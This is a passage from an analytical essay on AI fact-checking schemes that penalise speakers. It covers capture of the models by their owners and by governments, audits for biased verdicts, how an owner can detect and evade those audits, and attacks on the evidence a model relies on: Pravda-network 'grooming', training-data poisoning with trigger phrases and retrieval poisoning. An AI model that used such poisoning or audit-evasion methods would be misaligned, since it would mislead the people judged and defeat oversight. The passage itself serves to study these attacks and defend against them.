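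The model also has to use the band, and models often don't. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave AI judges 150 claims that a public dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The instructions explained when to answer "conflicting", forbade choosing a side in such cases and demonstrated the label three times. A panel of three judges still chose a side on 18.7% of the claims, and single models did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a warning about long use by patients with lung disease. The panel answered "refutes" with 96% confidence, so a rule that penalizes only confident verdicts would not have helped.

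When Xu asked two of the models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. An operator can ask that question separately and impose no penalty if the answer is "yes". Xu found that a similar approach also led models to call one-sided evidence conflicting, so some false claims would go unpenalised. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

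Operators may prefer to keep the threshold secret. Meta does not say how many ratings make an account a repeat offender, according to Desmarais. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy lasts, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its results. A publisher that can estimate its posts' scores with a similar model can find a fixed cut-off on a 100-point scale with about seven test posts, since each result halves the remaining range. Secrecy therefore favours large publishers, which have the means to do this, over freelancers, who mostly don't. Secrecy also adds to the uncertainty that makes honest speakers overcautious. Because Meta's threshold is secret, nobody outside the company can tell whether a Bosnian page with ten fact-checks should have lost its income.

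A better defence is to base the verdict on things that people can't easily change without defeating their own purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam in a Brazilian social network's reviews. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing its link to malicious software makes it useless to the spammer. In a false accusation, the equivalent of the link is the belief that readers take away, since the accuser gains nothing if readers stop believing it. Judging that belief takes more work than judging a sentence, and the people judging it first have to agree on what it is.

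Operators can also limit who may complain. They could accept complaints only from people named in the claim, as defamation law roughly does, which would stop people from filing complaints against everything a rival publishes. But nobody could then complain about the clay-bed advertiser's claim that South Korea leads the world in tuberculosis, because it names no one. Refusing complaints from organised campaigns, as South Korea's KISO allows, would shut out some patients' groups along with political groups. A refundable deposit deters frivolous complaints, but mostly those from people with little money.

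A scheme can leave complaints open to everyone if it also checks claims that nobody reported. In the example of the two politicians, a random sample of 50 claims from each would turn up about five false claims per politician, and the operator would see that the gap in reports came from the reporters. The operator could then base account penalties on the sample alone. For 1,000 accounts, that means 50,000 checks a month, most of them on true, undisputed claims.

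## Who controls the model

Capture happens when a party with a stake in the verdicts controls or steadily influences them. Speakers and complainants usually influence one verdict at a time, but the owner of a scheme, or a government with power over the owner, can shift thousands without looking at any particular case.

Suppose a town council runs a scheme that judges claims about local affairs. It could protect itself at any of six points:

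| What the council changes | What happens to the verdicts |
|---|---|
| The choice of model | If the maker trained the model to avoid a subject, it finds little to support claims about that subject |
| The hidden instructions that go to the model with every question | "Treat press reports as biased" weakens every claim that rests on a newspaper |
| The list of trusted sources | Without the local paper, the council's own website is the main source on its contracts |
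| The definitions of the labels | If "false" now covers missing context, a critic who would have received a note pays a penalty |
| The training | Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can teach the model to treat criticism of the council as unproven |
| The timing of updates | A new version replaces the old one overnight, and nobody outside knows |

Ordinary quality checks can miss such changes. Suppose the scheme judges 10,000 claims a month, and 200 of them are accurate criticisms of the council that rest on the local paper's reporting. If the council drops the paper from the list and the model checks only whether listed sources support a claim, it may judge all 200 false. The overall error rate would rise by only two percentage points. A reviewer who rechecks 200 verdicts at random would find about four of these errors, and might not notice that all four concern the council.

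### Changes to Grok's instructions

The chatbot Grok is the best-documented case. Its maker, Elon Musk's company xAI, has published the instructions sent with every question (the "system prompt"), and Musk complains about Grok's answers in public.

In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an xAI co-founder said an employee had changed the instructions without approval. In May another staff member, also acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled it. If xAI's explanations are right, Musk ordered neither change, but one employee could alter Grok's answers on a subject for everyone who asked.

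Other changes followed Musk's complaints. According to WUSF (2025), Grok's answer for the greatest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix that by morning, and the answer became low fertility rates, a frequent concern of his. In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. By early July, Grok's instructions were to assume that the media could be biased, as Fortune (2025) reported, and to give "politically incorrect" answers.

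The *New York Times* tested the effect of such instructions by putting 41 questions from a political survey to Grok through its API, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters applied the instructions that xAI had used on different dates, which largely separates their effect from that of new training. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May 16 instructions, but answered under the July 6 instructions that data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. That doesn't strictly contradict what Grok had said in June, because one side can commit more attacks while the other kills more people, so an instruction can change a verdict just by changing which measure the model uses.

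By July 11, updates to Grok's instructions had moved more than half of its answers to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved left, according to a *Times* passage quoted in FlowingData (2025). A business version of Grok without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The questions came from an opinion survey, so the results measure slant rather than accuracy. They show that a few sentences of instructions can change a model's answers substantially, though not always in the direction the owner wants.

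The instructions also changed within days. After Grok praised Hitler in early July, xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" line. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces an instruction added on July 12, which required Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. On July 15 xAI restored an instruction that allowed politically incorrect answers. If penalties had depended on Grok's verdicts, two people who made the same claim a week apart could have received different ones.

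An owner's views can also influence a model's answers without being written into its instructions. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before it answered a controversial question. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the company's explanation that the model, when asked "What do you think?", inferred that it should match its maker's position. xAI then changed the instructions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same conversations about abortion on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. The positions Grok took had changed, and so had the kinds of user it gave a position to, but an outsider can't tell whether xAI intended this.

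Musk says he wants a politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking" chatbot, and he believes that a model trained on the press inherits its bias. The worry has some basis, since the *New York Times* was wrong about Kai Spears and a checker that treats every newspaper report as true will repeat such mistakes. However, telling a model to distrust the press in general doesn't help it identify the mistaken reports, and makes it discount accurate ones too.

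Grok models already draft some of the notes that stop a post from earning money on X. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists posts in which Musk invited users to supply "divisive facts" for training Grok and announced that a lightweight Grok would replace X's recommendation algorithm. After that change, a slant in Grok could affect both the notes on a post and how many people see it.

### Governments as customers and regulators

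In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the models' answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. As reasons, the order cites one model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Vikings in images, and another that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. According to the order, the government should hesitate to regulate private products but has a duty not to buy inaccurate ones.

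A customer may reasonably demand accuracy, but the problem is who decides what counts as ideology. The order calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" an ideology and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among its concepts. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to make its model cautious about topics such as research on racial discrimination in hiring. This incentive isn't evidence that any company has done so.

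*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the guidance that followed the order, is more useful than the order's title suggests. It allows agencies to ask for a model's system prompts, the kinds of output its filters restrict, and the results of bias tests such as paired prompts on political topics. Agencies may also ask what a vendor changed to satisfy any government other than the US federal government. Someone judging a truth-verdict scheme would want the same information, and would also want to know what the vendor changed to satisfy the federal government, which the guidance does not list.

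In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, first proposed that contractors make "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality. Its June draft dropped that qualifier, as the law firm Jenner & Block pointed out. After companies objected, the final clause, effective October 19, called for "reasonable efforts" at factual answers and mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles". But *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can still run automated tests for truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". It can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem.

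Here too, automated tests of truthfulness can lead to a penalty, and the accused is a technology company. The company can't know in advance which factors the government will choose, much as Californian doctors couldn't look up the scientific consensus. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that increases bias or makes the model less truthful, and a penalty scheme could usefully require the same of its supplier.

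China regulates what models may produce for the public. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require output to reflect "core socialist values". Their stated purposes are the healthy development of the technology and the protection of national security and the public interest. The rules also call on developers to make training data more truthful and accurate, but they set no priority between accuracy and the other aims if they conflict.

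Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat Wikipedia passages about 421 social and political topics. A model should refuse this easy task only if something restricts the subject. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused often on topics that China censors, while OpenAI's models did not. Restrictions can also cover another country's politics. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, cites journalists' tests in which Russian models censored Chinese domestic politics and Chinese models restricted discussion of Russian politics.

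When a chatbot refuses to answer, the user can ask elsewhere. In a penalty scheme, the effect of a refusal depends on how the software records it. If a refusal counts as "no evidence found" and the speaker bears the burden of proof, the scheme will penalize everyone who makes a claim about a subject the model avoids. The scheme should record refusals separately and send those claims to a person.

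### Governments judging claims about themselves

In 2023 India's government gave itself the power to set up a fact-check unit for online content about its own business. According to the Free Press Journal, if the unit called a post fake, false or misleading, the platform had to take it down or be ready to defend it in court. A platform with millions of posts has little reason to defend any one of them. Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024) predicted that the unit would consist entirely of government appointees.

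The government argued that it knew the facts about its own work best. That is often true. A ministry knows, for example, how many doses of a vaccine it bought. But this is a reason for the ministry to publish its purchase records as evidence, and doesn't justify letting it issue the verdict.

The comedian Kunal Kamra and others challenged the rule. Two judges of the Bombay High Court split on it in early 2024, and in September a third broke the tie against the government. The central objection, according to Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment*, was that the rule made the government the final judge of "fake news" about itself. Rediff's *'Unconstitutional': HC formally strikes down govt's fact checking unit* (2024) reports that the third judge also found the rule so vague and broad that it could have a chilling effect on both users and platforms.

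The ruling did not end official influence over posts in India, because the government can order removals without issuing a truth verdict. Kamra also challenged Sahyog, a portal for takedown orders, but the court adjourned that case indefinitely in September 2026 (Benwal 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). On November 25 an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing sued two ministries and Meta over India's automated blocking rules. The official alleges in the petition that Meta's systems have become "an instrument for the suppression of lawful political expression" (Sinha 2026, *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*), and the court has yet to rule. Designers can still learn from these cases that barring a government from judging truth achieves less if it can get the same post removed on other grounds.

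Singapore's law lets ministers decide whether a claim is true. *When the Government Says You're Fake News* (Shackford, 2019) recounts the dispute that led to the law. In November 2018 the website States Times Review claimed that Malaysian authorities were investigating Singapore's prime minister over a corruption scandal. Singapore's central bank called the story baseless, but the site's founder, Alex Tan, who was in Australia, refused to take it down, and Facebook declined to remove a post promoting it. The following April the government introduced a bill to let officials order removals and warnings, with fines of up to $740,000 and possible prison terms. An association that included Facebook, Google and Twitter objected that the government alone would decide what counted as true.

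The law took effect in October 2019. Ministers defended it partly by arguing that a correction notice usually leaves the original post online, so readers can see both versions. This is milder than removal and may be a good remedy for a plain factual error. But a minister can order a correction to a post criticising that minister's own department, and the recipient has to ask the minister to reconsider before appealing to the High Court. That November the government ordered Tan to correct another post. Tan refused again, and this time Facebook attached the government's notice.

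In March 2019 Russia's President Putin signed a law that allows fines, and potentially jail, for spreading fake news. The Russian state also sponsors the Global Fact-Checking Network. Its name resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network, whose code South Korea's regulator plans to require. A rule that accepted verdicts from any "international fact-checking network" would admit both. The head of the Russian state news agency TASS, quoted by Asmolov, says the Russian network uses AI to identify false information and its sources. Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent, not as evidence of a working system.

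Asmolov proposes using AI to set out competing accounts of an event instead of ruling on them, because a tool that issues no rulings is less useful to a censor. This suits disputes over who provoked a war. It works badly for a claim that a particular hospital is still standing, because giving both accounts equal space would help a government that had just bombed it.

The Indian judgment suggests that private schemes, too, should not penalize claims about their own operators, owners or funders. Under this rule, X could still put a note under a false post about Musk, but the post's author would keep the income from it.

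### Whether readers notice

Owners might hesitate to slant a checker if its users would notice and stop believing it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 705 Americans. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-5.1, instructed one to reflect a left-leaning ideology and the other a right-leaning one, and gave each a different list of news outlets to search. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and rated their trust in the headlines again.

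Both chatbots were right most of the time, but their accuracy varied with how they were configured. The left-leaning one correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%. If the same rates held for 1,000 true claims, the first would fail to recognise 90 to 120 of them and the second 140 to 200. Some of the chatbots' failures were verdicts of "unverifiable" rather than "false".

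When a chatbot correctly called a true headline true, trust rose by 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second. When it got a true headline wrong, trust fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points respectively. Most participants could tell which way a chatbot leaned, but that made little difference to how far they followed it. It mattered slightly for true headlines that favoured the other side.

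When participants in the second experiment could choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. An owner who slants a checker towards its users' views may therefore lose few of them.

Two features of the study's design probably made these chatbots more accurate than one whose owner wanted to skew its verdicts. He and colleagues told both chatbots to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible, and all the false headlines and 38% of the true ones came from fact-checkers, so a chatbot could often find the published verdict. That kind of owner would first remove sites like Snopes from the sources the chatbot is told to cite.

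### Detecting unequal treatment from outside

An outsider who can submit claims to a scheme can test it without seeing its instructions. Suppose an auditor writes 500 pairs of claims that differ only in the party they name, such as "Party A voted against the 2024 school budget" and "Party B voted against the 2024 school budget", where both parties did. The scheme judges all 1,000 claims, and the auditor sorts the pairs:

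| | Party B's claim flagged | Party B's claim not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Party A's claim flagged | 60 | 15 |
| Party A's claim not flagged | 37 | 388 |

In 448 pairs the scheme treated both parties alike, so those pairs are no evidence of bias. In the other 52 it flagged only one. If it treats the parties equally, each of the 52 is like the toss of a fair coin, and about 26 should fall on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that. With b and c as the two unequal counts, it is

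(b − c)² / (b + c) = (15 − 37)² / (15 + 37) = 484 / 52 ≈ 9.3.

The scheme flags Party B's claims 4.4 percentage points more often than Party A's (97 of 500 against 75 of 500). If it treated the parties equally, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

Detecting a smaller bias takes more pairs. If the 52 pairs had split 20 to 32, the result would be 2.8, and chance alone produces a result at least that large about one time in ten. With 2,000 pairs and the same rates, the split would be 80 to 128 and the result 11.1, which chance alone would match or exceed less than once in a thousand. An owner who keeps the bias slight can therefore escape detection in a small audit, but not in a large enough one.

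Writing the pairs is the hard part, because when the auditor swaps the names in a real accusation, one version is usually true and the other false, and the checker should give them different verdicts. The auditor can instead use facts that hold for both parties, or invent events and supply the same evidence file with the names exchanged. Two people should then recheck the 52 unequal pairs, because a couple of dozen badly matched ones would be enough to produce the whole result. Variation between a model's runs also adds unequal pairs on both sides and can hide a real bias, so it helps to submit each claim several times and take the most common verdict.

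McNemar's test does not show what caused the gap. Repeating the audit on the bare model, without the operator's instructions and source list, would help, as testing the business version of Grok did in the *Times* test. If the gap disappears, the operator's set-up produced it, and if it remains, it comes from the model's training and may be unintentional. The audit also does not detect an owner who judges every claim fairly but submits only one party's claims. If a company owns the scheme, pairs of claims naming the company and a competitor would be more informative than pairs naming parties.

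Dai and colleagues repeated their test every two weeks and found changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. The researchers suggest these changes may be linked to the war in Gaza and to a Texas bill on abortion pills, but the timing is their only evidence.

### Safeguards and how owners evade them

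| Safeguard | What it prevents | How a determined owner evades it |
|---|---|---|
| Several models from different makers | One maker's bias deciding every case | Chooses the panel, or gives every model the same slanted instructions and sources |
| A fixed model version | Unannounced updates | Changes the instructions, the sources or the labels instead |
| Published instructions | Openly slanted wording | Trains the slant into the model, or runs different instructions from those it publishes |
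| Outside audits | Unequal treatment that shows in the verdicts | Recognises the auditor's claims and treats them fairly |
| Separate funding | Threats to cut the budget | Controls access to the model or the data |

None of these safeguards is enough on its own against an owner who is willing to cheat. An owner who can choose a panel of five models that decides by majority needs only three with the right slant to control the verdict. A scheme that fixes the model version still needs a way to change it, because an old model falls behind events and may lack fixes for known errors. The scheme could announce each change in advance, run the matched-pair audit on the new version and suspend penalties until the results are public.

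Audits are harder to evade if they look like ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the test and cut emissions while it ran. A scheme could also detect an audit from 1,000 similarly worded claims sent from one university's account, and check those claims more carefully than usual. Auditors should spread their claims over weeks and many accounts and word them like real complaints. The law should allow this even if the operator's terms of service forbid it.

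Financial independence is the hardest safeguard to arrange. A checker paid by a platform risks its income if it embarrasses that platform, and state funding creates a similar problem for claims about the state. A fixed levy on all large platforms, paid to a body that none of them controls, would remove the most direct threat, but checkers would still depend on platforms for access. Valérie Bélair-Gagnon, writing on Balkinization, points out that a fact-checking start-up may survive only as long as Meta or Google lets it use their interfaces.

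The safeguard that leaves an owner the least room to slant verdicts combines several of these. The operator uses a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, and publishes the exact version, instructions, source list and evidence file with each verdict. The accused speaker, or an expert acting for the speaker, can then rerun the case. If the published set-up returns "true" in 19 of 20 runs and the scheme returned "false", a single mismatch may be chance. If mismatches keep happening with claims about the operator's friends, the operator is probably not using the published set-up. The owner can still train a slant into the model itself, but outsiders can test the downloaded model for as long as they like without the owner knowing.

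## Protecting the evidence the model relies on

Even an honest owner who publishes the model, its instructions and its source list depends on text that other people wrote. That text can affect a verdict in two ways. Developers train the model on a huge collection of documents, mostly web pages, and the model can later use what it learned from them. When the software checks a claim, it also searches for documents and passes them to the model, a step called retrieval. Training text is usually months old by the time someone uses the model, but a retrieved page may have gone online an hour ago.

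| | Training data | Retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Who can influence it | Anyone whose pages a developer collects, though they rarely learn whether the developer kept them | Anyone whose page ranks high in a search for the claim |
| How long it takes | Months or more | Hours or days |
| What trace it leaves | None in the answer | A list of pages, if the operator records it |
| How to repair it | Train the model further or replace it | Drop the page and run the check again |

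Retrieval is the easier target for someone trying to influence a single verdict, but an operator with good records can also notice and undo the interference more easily.

A penalty gives many more people a reason to plant misleading articles for the model to find. For example, a South Korean advertiser blamed concrete floors for tuberculosis in order to sell clay beds. Suppose a "false" verdict would cost the advertiser 9,000 in lost income, and twenty articles on cheap websites would cost 600. If those articles raise the chance of escaping the verdict by ten percentage points, they save the advertiser 900 on average, which is more than they cost. A rival bed-maker has a similar reason to pay for articles that make a true advertisement look false.

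### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to influence AI models with planted text comes from about 150 websites known as the Pravda network, which republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the sites published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The non-profit concluded that the articles are probably meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

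NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in a third of their answers, and 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda articles. When asked why President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's Truth Social app, six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact, although the app had never been available in Ukraine. One cited three articles, all from the same Pravda site.

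Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Misinformation Review. They used 13 prompts, of which five came from NewsGuard, three covered widely debunked claims and five covered details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Of 416 answers, 21 supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to Pravda sites, but only four of those used the links to support the claim. Nearly all 34 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts or the ones about Pravda-only details. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", topics on which reputable sources have published little, so a search finds whatever is left.

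They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using prompts meant to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting claims as misinformation even when a chatbot had flagged them as doubtful. The last criticism is only partly fair. NewsGuard did count answers that repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution, but it put outright debunks in a separate category.

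Newer tests have also produced different figures. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI, 2026), deliberately used questions about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes by far the largest test, in which software wrote the questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

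| Test | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims in three styles, to ten chatbots | 450 | 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it, 18.22% gave no answer |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts to four chatbots in two countries, four times each | 416 | 5% supported the claim, 8% linked to a Pravda site |
| Demos, July 2026, in InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned outlet, to five models | 3,000 | About one in six supported the claim, 31% used it without naming its origin, 52% refuted it |
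| GDI, October 2026 | Contested or false claims in data voids, to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 128 each | 70% and 71% repeated the claim, with or without a caveat |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions to five models | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives, and fewer on ordinary questions about Ukraine |

Much of this spread probably comes from the choice of questions and from what each tester counted as a failure. In GDI's test, 48% of the Mistral answers that repeated the claim presented it as plain fact, compared with 28% for Claude. Those answers made up about a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of all Claude's.

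Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best guide to what a person asking about the war will see. A penalty scheme faces a different mix of questions, because someone with a stake in the result chooses the claim. If an accused speaker or a complainant can pick a subject that only planted pages cover, data voids will come up much more often in the scheme than in the public's questions. Formal complaints often raise very specific questions on poorly covered topics. Alyukov and colleagues find it reassuring that a false answer requires such a question, but this is less reassuring for a penalty scheme.

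The distinction between grooming and data voids also matters less here than it does to researchers, because a propagandist can create a void by inventing an event. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russia had not, so no mainstream outlet had reported the village's capture. Mistral's replies ranged from "There is no evidence" to a statement that Russia had taken it. If a month's income had depended on the verdict, a reporter who correctly wrote that Volnoye was in Ukrainian hands could have kept or lost that income depending on the run.

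### What 250 documents can do

An experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute makes the training route look more alarming. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by random words. The attack worked if the finished model wrote normally until the phrase appeared and then produced gibberish.

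The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 on models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues' experiment does not show that 250 web pages can make a model call a true claim false. The trigger phrase in their poisoned documents appeared nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicted what those documents taught, whereas a false statement about a public figure has to compete with every accurate article on the subject. They also did not test whether the trigger would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and they found that training on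 more clean text gradually weakened a similar attack. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in a 70-billion-parameter model by training it further on invented documents, usually 40,000 for each fact. Plausible falsehoods, such as a made-up decision by a golfer, persisted even when a second model argued against them, while falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, were much more fragile. The researchers controlled the training, whereas an outsider would have to get the invented pages past a developer's filters. But most claims that lead to complaints are of the plausible kind.

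A model's confidence may not reveal that it has been misled. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), repeated falsehoods moved models from right answers to wrong ones without making them less certain, so requiring high confidence before a penalty would not help.

A government can have a similar effect by publishing a lot. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in an open training collection matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. When they trained an open model on as few as 6,400 such documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The study measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were accurate, but a checker biased towards an institution will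 probably require more evidence for criticism of it.

Developers can filter some of this out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the training data. An operator who buys a finished model can only ask the developer what it removed.

### Planted documents in a search

In an experiment called PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues (2024) attacked a question-answering system by planting five texts per question in its database of millions. The system gave the answer they had chosen about 90% of the time. Their texts were in the database from the start. On the open web, planted pages also have to outrank genuine reporting, so an attack on a well-covered claim should succeed less often. This obstacle is smaller in a data void, where there is little genuine reporting.

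Genuine but partisan documents can also mislead a model. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and let them retrieve articles from the rival countries' state media. They scored answers against Wikipedia. Retrieving state media lowered the score in 8 of 16 set-ups and raised it in two, while retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in seven of eight. The gain from Wikipedia is unsurprising, since Wikipedia also supplied the answers. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may weigh such sources better.

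These attacks change the evidence the model relies on, while the persuasive rewriting that Leite and colleagues tested changes the claim itself. Someone facing a large penalty could try both.

### Fighting over the source lists

Operators protect retrieval mainly with lists of sites to trust or exclude. Companies such as NewsGuard, which gives the Pravda network 7.5 out of 100, sell reliability ratings. Wikipedia's editors publish a list of sources they consider reliable or unreliable, and in 2017 they judged the *Daily Mail* generally unreliable. Governments contribute sanctions lists and official databases. Anyone who gets one site's status changed on such a list can affect thousands of verdicts at once, and so gains far more than by winning a single case.

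A penalty scheme should apply the source rating that was in force on the day an article appeared, because later changes can put old articles in a different category. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year since 2013, but their source for the labels had reclassified the parent agency of Voice of America from independent to state-controlled only in 2025. As a result, 58.3% of the 15.7 million English pages from American state media counted as state-controlled, including pages published ten years before the change. Under the previous label, none would have. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and checked that their overall trend holds with older labels.

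The organisations that rate sources also have their own interests. NewsGuard sells its ratings, and GDI compiles exclusion lists, which its own report proposes as a partial solution. Both may still be right, but an operator deciding whether to buy a rater's list should not rely on that rater's own tests. Small outlets may not have been rated by anyone. If a scheme accepts only rated sources, an investigation by an unrated two-person local newspaper can't be used as evidence against the council it exposed.

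Political disputes over these lists are hard to settle with data. DeVerna and colleagues found that chatbots with web search mostly cited outlets with a liberal audience, as measured by who had shared them on Twitter. A conservative who faces a penalty can fairly object to that imbalance. But the measure doesn't show whether an outlet is accurate, and a list with balanced audiences could still include unreliable outlets on both sides.

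Wikipedia is an attractive target because models both train on it and retrieve it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that contributors had steadily cited Pravda sites, which can bring material from sanctioned outlets into articles that look neutral. It also found Pravda content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini that did not mention the network's links to Russia. Someone who wants to discredit an honest newspaper can also campaign for editors to list it as unreliable. Volunteers decide this in long public discussions, and a company with money at stake can pay people to take part.

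Governments can edit the official databases they run, even though outsiders can't easily do so. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention added a statement to its website that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, although the research had not changed. A checker that ranks official pages above all other sources might have reversed its verdict on thousands of posts overnight and started penalizing doctors for repeating what the agency had said the week before.

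An operator can run each serious case twice, using source lists that different organisations compiled, and impose no penalty if the verdicts differ. This doubles the computing required. A complainant then gains much less by corrupting one list, but an accused speaker can still escape a penalty that way, so the operator should have a person review cases where the verdicts differ.

### Relying on fact-checkers who are losing their funding

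AI checkers do best on claims that a human has already checked, as DeVerna and colleagues' experiment with PolitiFact summaries showed. But professional fact-checkers have lost much of their funding since early 2025, and Meta no longer pays for fact-checks in the United States. If other funders also stop paying because AI verdicts are cheap, those verdicts will get worse.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of claims that have a human fact-check and on 60% of those that don't. If fact-checkers have covered 300 of 1,000 claims, the model gets 690 right (270 plus 420). If budget cuts reduce their coverage to 100 claims, it gets 630 right (90 plus 540). An operator who tests the model only on claims with published fact-checks will measure 90% before and after the cuts and miss the decline. The operator should track what share of incoming claims has a human fact-check and test the model separately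 on those that don't.

Reliable news is also becoming harder for software to obtain. Li and colleagues studied state-owned and public media in English web collections that developers use for training. In 2013, 39% of those pages came from outlets under government editorial control, and the rest came from broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. By 2025 the controlled share had reached 93%. The latest jump came mostly from publishers blocking the software that collects web pages, which cut the number of independent pages several-fold. State and public media together make up less than 1% of all English pages, so the effect on English answers may be small. They supply 7.8% of collected web text in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur, most of it from controlled outlets. A checker in those languages has much less independent text to compare with a government's version.

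AI verdicts can also become evidence for other AI verdicts. Objection promised a permanent public page for each of its rulings, and another company's software could retrieve that page and treat it as a human reporter's investigation. Grok already cites Community Notes, some of which a Grok model wrote. A scheme should exclude machine-written verdicts from its evidence and retrieve the documents they were based on instead.

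Operators who save money with AI could spend some of it on the human work the AI depends on. The simplest way is to pay a fact-checker to investigate fully before every heavy penalty, and to publish the result. There should be few such cases, and each published check makes similar claims easier to judge later.

### How well the safeguards work

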